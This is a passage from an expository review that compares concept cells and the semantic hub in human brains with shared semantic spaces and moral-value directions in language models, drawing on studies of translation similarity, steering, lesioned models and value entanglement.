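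A unit that responded to one picture might also have responded to many things the patient never saw. Each concept also very probably has more than one cell. The wires pick up a tiny fraction of the neurons in the region, so if only one cell responded to Jennifer Aniston, the chance of finding it would be close to zero. Yet researchers regularly find such cells, which suggests that many neurons respond to each familiar person.

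The cells already responded selectively to particular concepts before the patients learned the story. When patients recalled it, concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala became more active in the seconds before the matching picture appeared. They were active together again during deep sleep, but not in the order of the story. The cells therefore seem to represent the story's content rather than its sequence.

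Concept cells can also link things that a person has encountered together. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe one that responded to photographs of Mr. T and to his written name. It also responded to Dolph Lundgren, who like Mr. T played an opponent in the *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. In other experiments, cells began responding to a new item soon after patients learned to pair it with one the cells already responded to. Arruda and Quian Quiroga think that concept cells provide a rough outline of an experience and point to other parts of the cortex that hold the details. Damasio's convergence zones would work in much the same way.

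### Concepts or visual features?

Other researchers have proposed that some of these cells are "feature neurons", which respond to any picture with a certain combination of visual features. Such a cell might respond to two actors because their faces are alike, even if the patient has never associated the two.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study behind this proposal showed each picture only once and counted any activity more than two standard deviations above a neuron's usual level as a response. If that activity were normally distributed, about 2.3% of pictures would pass this threshold by chance, so a neuron shown 500 pictures would appear to respond to 11 or 12 of them. They add that the supposed feature regions had odd shapes, with many weak responses inside them and many strong ones outside. Neurons that responded to a single person also took 438 milliseconds to do so, much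 longer than visual perception takes.

The objection about false positives is serious. The objection about timing is weaker, because a neuron that responds late could still depend on visual information from earlier stages. A better test is whether a cell responds to a name, since the written words "Jennifer Aniston" look nothing like her face. The 86 concept cells in the sleep study did respond to names. The other 228 selective units responded to a picture but not to the name, so a visual explanation remains possible for them, and both conceptual and visual cells may exist.

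A feature in a language model that activates on stories of betrayal may likewise track the idea or just the words that usually describe it, so it needs testing on stories that avoid those words.

### Are there cells for moral concepts?

The concept cells described so far respond to people, animals, objects and places, partly because of how researchers look for them. A search that begins with pictures is unlikely to find a cell for fairness. To look for one, researchers could show children dividing a cake equally, a referee punishing both teams for the same foul, and the word "fair". They would also need scenes that were equally pleasant and social but had nothing to do with fairness.

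Cells that respond to how much a person likes something are easier to find. Kehl, Mackay and colleagues (2024), in *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, recorded 2,416 neurons while 17 patients smelled 15 odours, said whether they liked each one and tried to identify it. Odour-sensitive neurons in the amygdala were more active for odours that the patients liked, and their average activity had a correlation of 0.56 with other people's ratings of how pleasant the odours were. Activity in the hippocampus predicted how well patients could identify odours. Liking and recognising an odour therefore depend partly on different neurons, but liking an odour is very different from approving of an honest act.

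### Patient H.M.

Surgeons treated the epilepsy of a man known as H.M. by removing most of the medial temporal lobe, where researchers later found concept cells, from both sides of his brain. He could no longer form new memories and lost some recent ones. According to Arruda and Quian Quiroga, he knew he had once had a birthday party but could not say where it took place or who came. He did about as well as healthy people on tests of general knowledge, but he had subtle problems with meaning, which researchers later attributed to damage that extended into the ATL.

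AM, the retired seaman with semantic dementia, had roughly the opposite problem. He could describe a recent day trip to France, but was losing his knowledge of ordinary things. The two cases suggest that most of what people know about the world does not depend on the region where concept cells are common. A neuron can therefore respond reliably to a concept even if the brain stores knowledge of that concept elsewhere.

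This argument has limits. H.M. had learned most of what he knew long before the operation. One theory is that memories depend on the hippocampus at first and the rest of the cortex gradually takes over, so more recent knowledge could still have depended on the tissue he lost. Also, many concept cells respond to particular people, and normal scores on general knowledge tests don't guarantee that his knowledge of individuals was intact.

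Interpreting a selective neuron in a language model requires similar care. A neuron might become active whenever one character betrays another, in both English and French stories. It may help the model understand what betrayal is, or it may only keep track of who betrayed whom in the current story. To find out, a researcher could remove the neuron and test the two abilities separately. If the model can still explain betrayal but confuses the traitor with the victim, the neuron's role was more like that of the tissue H.M. lost than that of the hub.

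## Whether models have a shared semantic space

Some artificial neurons behave much like concept cells. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes one that responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the written word "spider". The neuron is in CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. That training directly rewards similar activations for a picture and its description, so such neurons are not very surprising in CLIP. Most language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, which does not require them to represent an English sentence and its French translation similarly. The first of the five predictions is that they will do so anyway, in a shared semantic space somewhere between input and output.

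### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, proposed that language models have such a space and named it after the hub in the brain theory. The core of the hypothesis is an inequality:

similarity(sentence, its translation) > similarity(sentence, an unrelated sentence in the same language as the translation)

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two activations, which is 1 when they point the same way. The unrelated sentence is needed for comparison because, if any two sentences score 0.8, a score of 0.8 between a sentence and its translation is not evidence of shared meaning.

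The researchers tested this on 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama-2 and Llama-3, trained mostly on English; Baichuan-2, trained mostly on Chinese; and BLOOM, trained on a more balanced mix of languages. In all four, a sentence and its translation had more similar representations than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers.

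A further claim concerns the words that the shared space lies near. If one language dominates the training text, activations in the middle layers should be closer to that language's words, even when the input is in another language. Wu and colleagues tested this with the logit lens, a way of reading an intermediate layer as if it were the last one. A model normally gets its next-token probabilities by multiplying the final activation by a matrix O, which has a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does the same with the activation h at an earlier layer ℓ:

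p(token | layer ℓ) = softmax(O × h at layer ℓ)

Softmax turns scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose the next word in a Chinese sentence is "write", and the activation at that point is (2, 1). The vocabulary has only two tokens: the English word, with the row (1, 1), and the Chinese word, with the row (1, 0).

- The English word scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3.
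- The Chinese word scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2.
- The English word's probability is e³ ÷ (e³ + e²) = 0.73, which leaves 0.27 for the Chinese word.

The researchers ran Llama-3 on 1,000 Chinese passages from Wikipedia and compared the probability of the next word with that of its English translation at each layer. In the early layers, neither was more probable than chance. From about layer 17 to layer 31, the English word was more probable, even though the model was about to produce Chinese. In Baichuan-2, activations for English text were closer to Chinese words. In BLOOM, no language dominated the middle layers, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without a clear meaning. BLOOM still passed the translation test, so a model can have a shared space that is not close to the words of any one language.

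### Sums, code, pictures and sounds

Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on other kinds of input. The activation for "5+3" was more similar to the one for "five plus three" than to those for other sums. It was also more similar to "two plus six", which has the same value but shares no words or digits with it, than to sums with a different value. However, English was not clearly favored here. When the model was about to produce a number, the digit and the English word were about equally probable until around layer 25, after which the digit was more probable.

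In Python code, the activation before a function's argument was at first closer to the name of the argument's role, such as "end", than to the argument the programmer had written. It moved towards the written argument only in the last layers.

The strictest test used a formal notation that records who did what to whom. "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" should match the notation in which Eleanor is the seller better than one in which Evelyn is. Both notations contain the same words, so a model that only tracked which words appear would do no better than chance. Across 2,233 such sentences, the correct notation was closer to the sentence, although in BLOOM the difference was barely above chance. This is better evidence for a space organised by meaning than the translation test, in which a few matching names or nouns could produce much of the similarity.

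The researchers tested two models that accept images and text, LLaVA and Chameleon, on 1,000 captioned photographs. They tested a third model, SALMONN, on 1,000 sound clips with labels such as "duck quacking". The models represented photographs and clips more like their own descriptions than like other descriptions. The researchers point out that these models, unlike CLIP, weren't explicitly trained to make pictures and captions similar. But LLaVA uses an image encoder taken from CLIP, which may account for some of the similarity. Chameleon doesn't use CLIP, so its result is more informative.

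Pictures and words also matched only loosely. When LLaVA processed plain red, green, blue or black images, the colour's name was the nearest token in at best a little over 20% of cases, though that is far above chance in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

### Changing one kind of input with another

Similar activations could be a by-product of training that later layers ignore. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues used English words to change how models handled other kinds of input:

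| Input | Intervention | Intended output | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 846 sums such as "4=1+3" | Add the difference between "two" and "three" | "4=1+2+1" | Over 90% |
| 159 Python calls of the form range(end) | Add "start" minus "end" | range(0, end) | 67% |
| 48 cases with images of two colours | Replace one colour's activations using the word for a third colour | The new colour and the unchanged one | Over 80% |

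The image test controls for the possibility that inserting "green" merely made the model more likely to print "green". That should have made the model get the other colour wrong too, and the researchers counted only answers with both colours right. The arithmetic test is less convincing than its success rate suggests. Once the model has printed "4=1+2", adding 1 is the obvious way to finish the sum, so the extra "+1" is weak evidence of reasoning.

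The test closest to values concerned sentiment. The researchers steered the models while they continued the openings of 1,000 Spanish texts and 1,000 Chinese reviews. They subtracted the activation for "Bad" from the activation for "Good" at layer 17 and added five times the difference. In Llama-3, this English direction made Spanish and Chinese continuations more positive, and the opposite direction made them more negative. The English direction worked about as well as directions made from Spanish or Chinese words. Llama-2 gave similar results overall, with some exceptions. Negative steering with English words lowered the average sentiment score of Spanish text from 0.144 to 0.097, while the Spanish words "Bueno" and "Malo" left it at 0.143. Sentiment is only the tone of a text, so these results do not show that moral judgements transfer.

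These success rates all come from the best strength or layer the researchers tried, and the models are small and old by 2026 standards. The interventions show that later layers can use information from English while processing something else, but not how much of a model's ordinary work depends on this.

### Evidence from newer models

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a 30-million-feature replacement for the model's MLP neurons and traced which features influenced which others when the model gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

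The model used the same features for smallness, opposites and largeness in all three languages, while separate features represented the language of the answer. Of the 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts. But only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams, so a feature can be active in every language and still have more influence in some than in others.

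The researchers could change each part separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with synonym features found using an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. Swapping "small" for "hot" also worked in every language, as did changing the language of the answer while keeping its meaning. They had to raise the synonym features to about four times their natural strength before the output changed, which leaves some doubt about whether the model normally works this way.

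Lindsey and colleagues then measured how general the sharing was, using paragraphs on many topics and their translations. For each pair, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If each version activates 60 features and they share 40, then 80 features are active in total and the overlap is 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. So the sharing that Wu and colleagues found does not disappear in larger models. This measurement also does not rely on the logit lens.

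The researchers say that the method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the replacement model captures the original imperfectly. These limits affect the overlap measurements less, because those measurements do not depend on choosing prompts whose diagrams make sense.

### Is the shared space English?

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku are multilingual but that English is the default output. The features for largeness, for example, had a stronger direct effect on the English words "large" and "big" than on their translations. This would explain why the logit lens often produces English. The lens converts an intermediate activation directly into word predictions, and the top prediction could be English even if the activation represents a meaning common to all languages.

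Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested how much the answer depends on the tool. Across up to 12 models and 27 languages, they compared the logit lens with a probe that ignores output words. This probe learns where each language's activations tend to lie, then identifies which language's region a new activation falls in. On the same activations, the logit lens pointed to English much more often. In Llama-3.1, for example, it still gave English a high probability between half and three-quarters of the way through the model, where the other probe already favoured the language of the prompt.

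The disagreement weakens the claim that models translate everything into English, but it does not refute the claim that they share meanings. An activation can carry a language and a meaning at once. Suppose that the first of two numbers depends on the language and the second on the meaning:

| | Broken promise | Sunny weather |
|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 5) | (1, −5) |
| French | (−1, 5) | (−1, −5) |

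A probe can identify the language perfectly from the first number, even though the English and French sentences about a promise are very similar, with a cosine of 24 ÷ 26 = 0.92. Bayazit and colleagues used a probe to tell languages apart in nearly every layer of OLMo-2, a mostly English model. Their probe cannot show whether OLMo-2 keeps its languages separate or adds a strong language signal to shared meanings.

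Experiments that move activations from one prompt to another are better suited to the question. Bayazit and colleagues cite work by Clément Dumas and colleagues (2025) that used this method to partly separate the language of an answer from its concept. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) describes similar findings: the model determines the language before the concept, and researchers can change either without changing the other. It also cites evidence that shared representations depend little on the mix of languages in training, which fits BLOOM's success on the translation test.

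An audio model provides another reason to doubt that the space is English. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) reports readings from the model's middle layers for 948 clips, with both clips and prompts in English. The leading word was English in 52.6% of readings and Chinese in 38.5%. For a clip of music, the word for music appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian. The language of the nearest words seems to vary with the model and the input, while the concept stays recognisable.

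Some of the similarity may come from training data rather than a hub. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared 58 models trained separately on different modalities and found that their representations tend to converge towards the structure of language. Separate models share no layers, so they can arrange concepts alike only because their training data reflect the same world. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) suggests something similar about people. It found that brain activity in native speakers of three languages varied along shared conceptual features. But separate models usually need a mathematical transformation to line up their activations. Wu and colleagues compared activations directly within one model, and steering with English words would fail if Spanish used different directions, so similar arrangements of concepts alone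 can't explain their results.

### What damaged language models get wrong

The fourth prediction is that damage blurs the distinctions between related concepts, starting with the most specific ones. Researchers have damaged language models and compared the resulting errors with those of patients, but mostly patients with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Aphasia differs from semantic dementia because it can affect grammar, speech sounds or access to words while leaving concepts largely intact.

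Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, added random noise to the weights of one layer of LLaVA at a time. The damaged models named pictures from a standard test that 278 stroke patients had also taken. The researchers sorted the answers into seven types. "Moth" for a butterfly counts as a semantic error, and "flitterfly" as an invented word. For 97.8% of patients, they found a damaged model that gave about as many answers of each type as the patient did, for at least six of the seven types.

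That figure is high partly because they searched 4,000 kinds of damage, each with 50 random variations, for the best match to each patient. When they drew only five kinds of damage at random, 34.9% of patients had a match this good. Artificial profiles that kept the frequency of each error type, but not how the types occur together, matched 25.8% of the time. The damaged models therefore reproduced some of the way patients' errors combine, but the effect was modest.

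Matching totals also don't show whether patients and the model make errors on the same pictures. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) tested this with 88 patients and 175 pictures in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*. The damaged LLaVA tended to name correctly the pictures that patients often named correctly (correlation 0.50). Semantic errors also tended to occur on the same pictures (0.32). Errors in which patients say a real word that resembles the right one only in sound did not (0.11). The researchers had predicted this because LLaVA does not assemble words from speech sounds.

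A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10% of the variation, and rare words such as "stethoscope" may be hard for both patients and models even if the two store concepts differently. The evidence on depth is mixed. The overall match with patients was best when the damage was in layer 22 of 40, which seems to support a hub in the middle, but the match for semantic errors, the ones most relevant to a hub, was best at layer 35.

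Other researchers found larger differences between models and patients. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, set weights to zero in five models with about 1 billion weights each and scored their text for the symptoms that clinicians look for in aphasia. All the symptoms appeared, but in very different proportions:

| Symptom | Human speech samples | Damaged models |
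|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Some of the human samples came from healthy people, so the figures for patients alone would differ somewhat. Even so, the contrast qualifies earlier reports of a close match. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025), for example, reported that damaging specialised parts of a model reproduces two classic types of aphasia. Roll and colleagues also found some damaged models that resembled one type of patient more than another, but only when they searched for such models.

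Their results on depth do not favour a hub in the middle either. Many semantic symptoms came mainly from damage to the first half of the model, and damage beyond about 70% of its depth had almost no effect. In the first naming study, by contrast, semantic errors came mostly from damage to layers 17 to 29 of 40. The studies used different models, tasks and kinds of damage, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

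Consistent with the prediction that partial damage does little, Roll and colleagues could remove parts of any single layer of a model with 7 billion weights without producing detectable symptoms. But noise in a single layer of the larger LLaVA often ruined its naming. This contrast resembles the split-hub simulation, in which a damaged half could do more harm than a missing one. No one has yet compared removal with noise on the same task in a large model, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

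Searching for attention heads whose removal causes a particular impairment can mislead, because a set that seems to control an ability in one story may have no special connection with that ability elsewhere. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of 11 models, disabled heads until a model's version of the Cinderella story resembled the speech of people with either Broca's aphasia, which is halting and ungrammatical, or Wernicke's aphasia, which is fluent but makes little sense. The sets of heads for the two types overlapped about three times as much as chance would predict. On new prompts the damaged models still wrote badly, but only 1 of 139 answers showed the intended type of aphasia. Adding a direction computed from real patients' transcripts produced the intended type in 67 of 153 answers.

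### The missing test for semantic dementia

None of these experiments tests for the order of loss seen in semantic dementia, and no published study seems to do so in a language model. The naming studies can't show this order because their scoring treats "dog" and "animal" as the same kind of error when the correct answer is "tiger". A suitable test would increase the damage in steps and check at each step whether the model can still tell a tiger from a lion, a cat from a dog, and an animal from a tool. It would also need to match the words for frequency, since "animal" is much more common than "tiger".

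Such a test might need retraining as well as damage. Jarvis, Klar and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia*, deleted neurons one after another from a small network that had learned the features of objects in a hierarchy. In one version, they retrained the network after every deletion, much as patients go on learning while their disease progresses. They measured errors as a percentage of those of an untrained network:

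| | Most general features | Most specific features |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 58% | 80% |
| Retraining after each deletion | 0% | 62.5% |

Without retraining after damage, Jarvis and colleagues' network lost general and specific knowledge together, though not equally. With retraining, it kept the general features and lost the specific ones, as patients do. The Rogers network produced the patients' pattern without retraining, but Jarvis and colleagues point out that it relied on thresholds at its output, which their network lacked. A language model's softmax is also nonlinear, so it is unclear which of the two networks a language model would resemble. If an ablated language model confused lying with cruelty as readily as with breaking a promise, the cause could be the absence of a hub or only the lack of retraining.

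### Whether the middle layers deserve the name

Every token in a transformer passes through every layer, so if that were enough to make the middle layers a hub, every layer would be a hub. The simulated hubs also forced inputs to combine, which passing through a transformer's middle layers does not do.

The activations in these layers give a better reason to call them a hub. In several models, inputs with the same meaning have the most similar activations in these layers, later layers can use what those activations share, and the language of the answer is represented partly separately from its content. The name is reasonable if a hub is a representation that combines different sources into one concept. The evidence is strong for languages and weaker for pictures and sounds, where the matches are looser and come from fewer models.

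The name "hub" is misleading if it suggests a compact region like the ATL. In Llama-3, English words were more probable than Chinese ones in nearly half the layers, and the shared features exist alongside others that track language, format and the next word. The lesion studies' results also differ on where damage affects meaning most. None of these studies has removed only the shared part of a concept, such as the directions that English, French and a photograph of a tiger have in common. If the model could then no longer recognise tigers in any language or in pictures, but still wrote grammatically and recognised hammers, the shared space would be functioning as a hub.

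## Where moral and value concepts appear in models

The second prediction is that if a language model has a shared semantic space, moral concepts lie in it among other concepts rather than in a separate module. Researchers usually look for moral concepts by computing a direction from the model's activations on moral texts, then checking at which layers the direction works and what else it affects.

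### Five moral foundations in 14 models

Moral foundations theory, from social psychology, sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (which covers purity and disgust). In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for all five in seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They studied a base version of each model, trained only to predict text, and a version that also received post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give acceptable answers.

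The researchers used about 200 one-sentence stories for each foundation and about 200 more that describe breaches of convention. In one care story, a girl smirks when a stranger drops their phone on a train. At each layer, the researchers computed a direction for each foundation by subtracting the average activation for the convention stories from the average for that foundation's stories. The convention stories also describe people misbehaving, so the direction is unlikely to reflect disapproval alone. J.S., the engineer with frontal damage, had largely lost the ability to distinguish moral violations from breaches of convention.

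Subtracting two averages always produces a direction, even if the texts differ only in incidental wording. The researchers therefore tested their directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They measured how far, on average, the scores of posts about a foundation would have to move to match those of non-moral posts, and divided this distance by the spread within the two sets of scores.

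All 35 combinations of base model and foundation showed some separation, with distances from 0.16 to 0.71, but the two sets of posts overlap heavily. If the scores follow bell curves whose averages are 0.4 apart, the curves share about 84% of their area. The AUC is the chance that a random post about the foundation outscores a random non-moral one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the study's threshold was only 0.55. Even Qwen2.5-7B, the base model with the clearest separation, averaged 0.66. These figures come from whichever layer separated the posts best, so a layer chosen in advance would probably do worse. The directions pick up something in new text, but they are too weak to classify single posts reliably.

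Base models have not been trained to give acceptable answers, so they must have learned these distinctions by predicting text. Post-training then changed them differently in each model family. At the base model's best layer, the separation rose by 0.35 for care in Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.25 for sanctity in Mistral-7B, but fell by 0.09 to 0.34 for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. This comparison is biased towards a fall because it uses the layer where the base model did best. Post-training also made the Llama directions more consistent. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, moral posts scored lower than non-moral ones in 33% of layers, the opposite of what the directions should produce. After post-training, this happened in 4% of layers.

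The evidence for five separate concepts is weaker than the evidence for moral concepts in general. Yu and colleagues compared the foundations with one another and found loyalty and authority close together in all 14 models, at distances of 0.06 to 0.27. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although moral foundations theory traditionally pairs it with care. Sanctity was separate from the other foundations in 12 models. The researchers take their results as support for the view that morality has several dimensions and does not reduce to harm. The models seem to represent morality along more than one dimension, but three groups would describe most of them better than five.

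### Which layers?

The hub-and-spoke theory suggests looking for moral concepts somewhere in the middle of a model, but whether they appear there seems to depend on the model family. Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for four of the models to measure how closely the ten best-matching features aligned with each moral direction. In the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the match was closest at layers 15 and 19 of 32. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was close at layer 3, poor from layer 7 to layer 15, and close again at layer 23. In Qwen3-30B, it stayed poor until it improved sharply at layer 39, near the end of the network. Different groups trained these autoencoders on different text, which may explain some of the difference.

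Where these concepts appear also depends on the measure. In Qwen2.5-7B, the separation between Reddit posts grew steadily towards the last layer. The best layer for steering was layer 3 in the post-trained version of that model, layer 14 in the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, and the last layer in the base Mistral-7B. Someone who relied on hub-and-spoke theory would start in a reasonable place in Llama, but in Qwen2.5-7B they would start where the sparse features match worst.

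### Steering moral answers

To test whether models use these directions, the researchers steered with them while the models answered a moral foundations questionnaire. They varied the steering strength from −20% to +20% of the typical size of the activations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose roughly linearly with steering strength. This result was easier to get because the researchers tried every layer and selected the one with the steepest response among those that passed their linearity test.

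The changes were modest. The post-trained Llama-3.1-8B had a slope of 1.42, so the strongest push would raise a score by about 0.28 points (1.42 × 0.2) on a five-point scale. Pushes of this size lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by at most 2.25 percentage points. A direction computed from stories about unkindness made models endorse care more strongly. It therefore seems to represent the subject of care rather than approval of what happens in the stories, which makes it a direction for a value concept.

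In four models, the researchers also steered with only the ten sparse features closest to each direction. This had a stronger effect than steering with the whole direction in 17 of 20 cases, though it lowered the post-trained Llama's MMLU score by up to 3.45 points. These ten features, out of about 131,000, don't clearly form a small moral module, because many of the features that line up with moral directions respond to much more than morality. One feature the researchers classed under authority responds to descriptions of company hierarchies, and another responds to job titles such as "assistant professor". One of the sanctity features responds to text about how the body processes drugs.

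This mixture fits the second prediction, though Yu and colleagues did not ablate the features to see whether only moral concepts would fail. They also worked only in English and measured moral behaviour only with questionnaires.

### Good deeds, good sentences and expensive watches

Concepts that share a space can interfere with one another. People can easily tell whether a sentence is grammatical even if it describes something terrible. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether language models also keep moral, grammatical and economic value separate.

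They started with 17 sentences about actions that ranged from selling counterfeit cancer medicine to donating a kidney to a stranger. They wrote four versions of each sentence with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, for a total of 68. They made a second set of 68 by adding background objects at four price levels to the same actions. In the kidney donation, for example, the nurse's watch ranges from a $25 Casio to one costing $7,500. Neither the errors nor the objects should affect how moral the action is.

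Human ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated, at 0.05, but the correlation in Qwen2.5 7B was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water in drought-stricken villages. The correlation between the model's moral and economic ratings was 0.73, whereas the correlation between human moral ratings and actual prices was only 0.05.

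The economic result is harder to interpret because the researchers compared the models with retail prices and did not ask people to do the same task. A model that has to rate the economic value of a whole sentence might reasonably count the kidney as well as the watch. Grammar has no such ambiguity, so the grammar results are stronger evidence of confusion.

Some models did much better than Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows how closely their ratings followed human moral ratings, which they should have ignored, and how closely their economic ratings followed price:

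| Model | Grammar ratings and human moral ratings | Economic ratings and human moral ratings | Economic ratings and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

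Gemma 3 27B did well on one test and badly on the other, while GPT-5.4 Nano did the reverse. Model size made almost no difference across all the models. The confusion was also mainly in one direction. Even Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with human ratings and hardly depended on grammar or price.

The researchers then computed a direction for each kind of value. The moral direction, for example, came from 48 sentences about virtuous acts and 48 about harmful ones. In Qwen2.5 7B, scores on the moral and grammatical directions correlated at up to 0.75. Moral and economic scores had a correlation of 0.37 at layer 9 but −0.80 at layer 17, where the sentences about good deeds had lower economic scores. Yet the model's final answers gave good deeds a higher economic value. Overlap at a single layer is therefore a poor predictor of a model's answers.

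Both base and post-trained versions showed the overlap, so post-training cannot be the only cause. Cho and colleagues suggest that models learn it partly from the word "good", which people use for deeds, sentences and objects alike. This fits how simulated hubs learn from context, but people hear the same uses of "good" and do not rate sentences about cruelty as less grammatical. Some language models may have weaker control than people, in the sense used by the controlled semantic cognition framework. The overlap also resembles what the common currency hypothesis proposes, though that hypothesis concerns choices between options, not ratings of grammar.

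### Removing a direction that overlaps with another

When two directions overlap, removing one from an activation also changes the activation's score on the other. Suppose the two-number model from the earlier example also has an economic direction, (1, 0). Its overlap with the moral direction, (0.6, 0.8), is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Ablating the moral direction changes the activation (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6). This lowers the economic score from 2 to 0.8, although the researcher meant to remove only moral information.

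Whether this does harm depends on where the original score came from. Suppose that (2, 1) comes from a sentence about a kidney donor, and that a sentence about a seller of fake medicine, with an equally expensive object in the background, gives (−0.4, −2.2):

| | Kidney donor | Medicine seller |
|---|---|---|
| Moral score | 2 | −2 |
| Economic score | 2 | −0.4 |
| Economic score after ablation | 0.8 | 0.8 |
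| Economic score after double ablation | −0.4 | 2 |

The original economic ratings differ even though the objects cost the same. Ablating the moral direction removes the difference, so in this case it makes the ratings more accurate. If the direction had carried real information about price, ablating it would have made the ratings less accurate.

Subtracting moral information from Qwen2.5 7B improved its economic and grammar ratings. At the best layer, the correlation between economic ratings and price rose from 0.20 to 0.55. The researchers found similar effects in two other models. But they had to use double ablation, which subtracts the moral part twice and so reverses it. Single ablation did not reliably weaken even the models' moral judgements, and the researchers are not sure why.

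In the two-number example, double ablation swaps the two economic scores, so it would not help. In a real model, moral information may also reach the answer by other routes, and the reversed signal may cancel some of it. Cho and colleagues mention redundancy as one possible explanation, and redundancy would fit the prediction that partial damage does little. Even double ablation left much of the model's moral judgement intact, lowering its correlation with human ratings in one test from 0.92 to 0.68.

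Ablating the value directions did not affect ratings of the size of animals, the temperature of US states or the wetness of weather. The intervention was therefore somewhat selective, but the researchers did not compare morality with other abstract, emotional concepts such as grief or luck.

### Finding values with classifiers

The quality of a direction depends on the texts it comes from. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, worked with the ten values in Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which include security, tradition and benevolence. When they asked GPT-4o for texts for and against security, the texts in favour often mentioned digital and financial matters and those against rarely did, so a direction from these texts would partly represent computers and money. To avoid this, they had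 GPT-4o turn each positive text into its opposite while changing as little else as possible. Of the 25 most frequent words, 17 then appeared on both sides, up from 3.

The researchers then trained a classifier for each value. It computes the probability that an activation e expresses the value:

probability = sigmoid(w · e + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and w scaled to length 1 is the value's direction. The formula gives the smallest push that raises the classifier's probability to a chosen level. Suppose w is the moral direction (0.6, 0.8) and b is −0.9, which matches the earlier cut-off of 0.9. The activation (2, 1) gives 2.0 − 0.9 = 1.1, a probability of 0.75. A probability of 0.9 requires about 2.2, so the activation needs a push of 1.1 units. A text at the neutral average, which scores −1.6 before b is added, needs a push of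 4.7.

Jin and colleagues steered Llama-2-7b-chat toward a target value at most of its layers and asked it for advice in situations where values conflict. Three human judges found that 79% to 87% of its answers put the target value first. When the researchers instead told the model to play someone who held the value, 30% to 43% of its answers did. Steering also worked when the prompt told the model to play someone who violated the value.

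However, the model's average score on four MMLU subjects, including astronomy, fell from 0.476 to 0.272, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing. A separate detector that switched off the steering for unrelated questions restored the score to 0.455, but it did not make the directions more selective. The smaller pushes that Yu and colleagues applied at a single layer did much less harm, so the size and number of pushes probably matter as much as the directions.

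The ten directions partly reproduced the structure of Schwartz's theory. Related values tended to have similar directions, but so did security and self-direction, which the theory treats as opposed. Jin and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between how the model and people understand values. The two directions may also be similar because texts about both values discuss similar decisions, such as whether to leave a steady job. If so, strengthening one value could also strengthen its opposite.

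### The same value in different languages

If values lie in a shared semantic space, a direction computed in one language should work in others. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, tested this with 12 values they call Chinese Social Values, which include patriotism, integrity and the rule of law. They had a language model write dilemmas, based on topics from the newspaper *People's Daily*, in which a person can either uphold a value or put short-term or personal gain first. After human checks, they had 14,400 dilemmas in Chinese and translations into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish.

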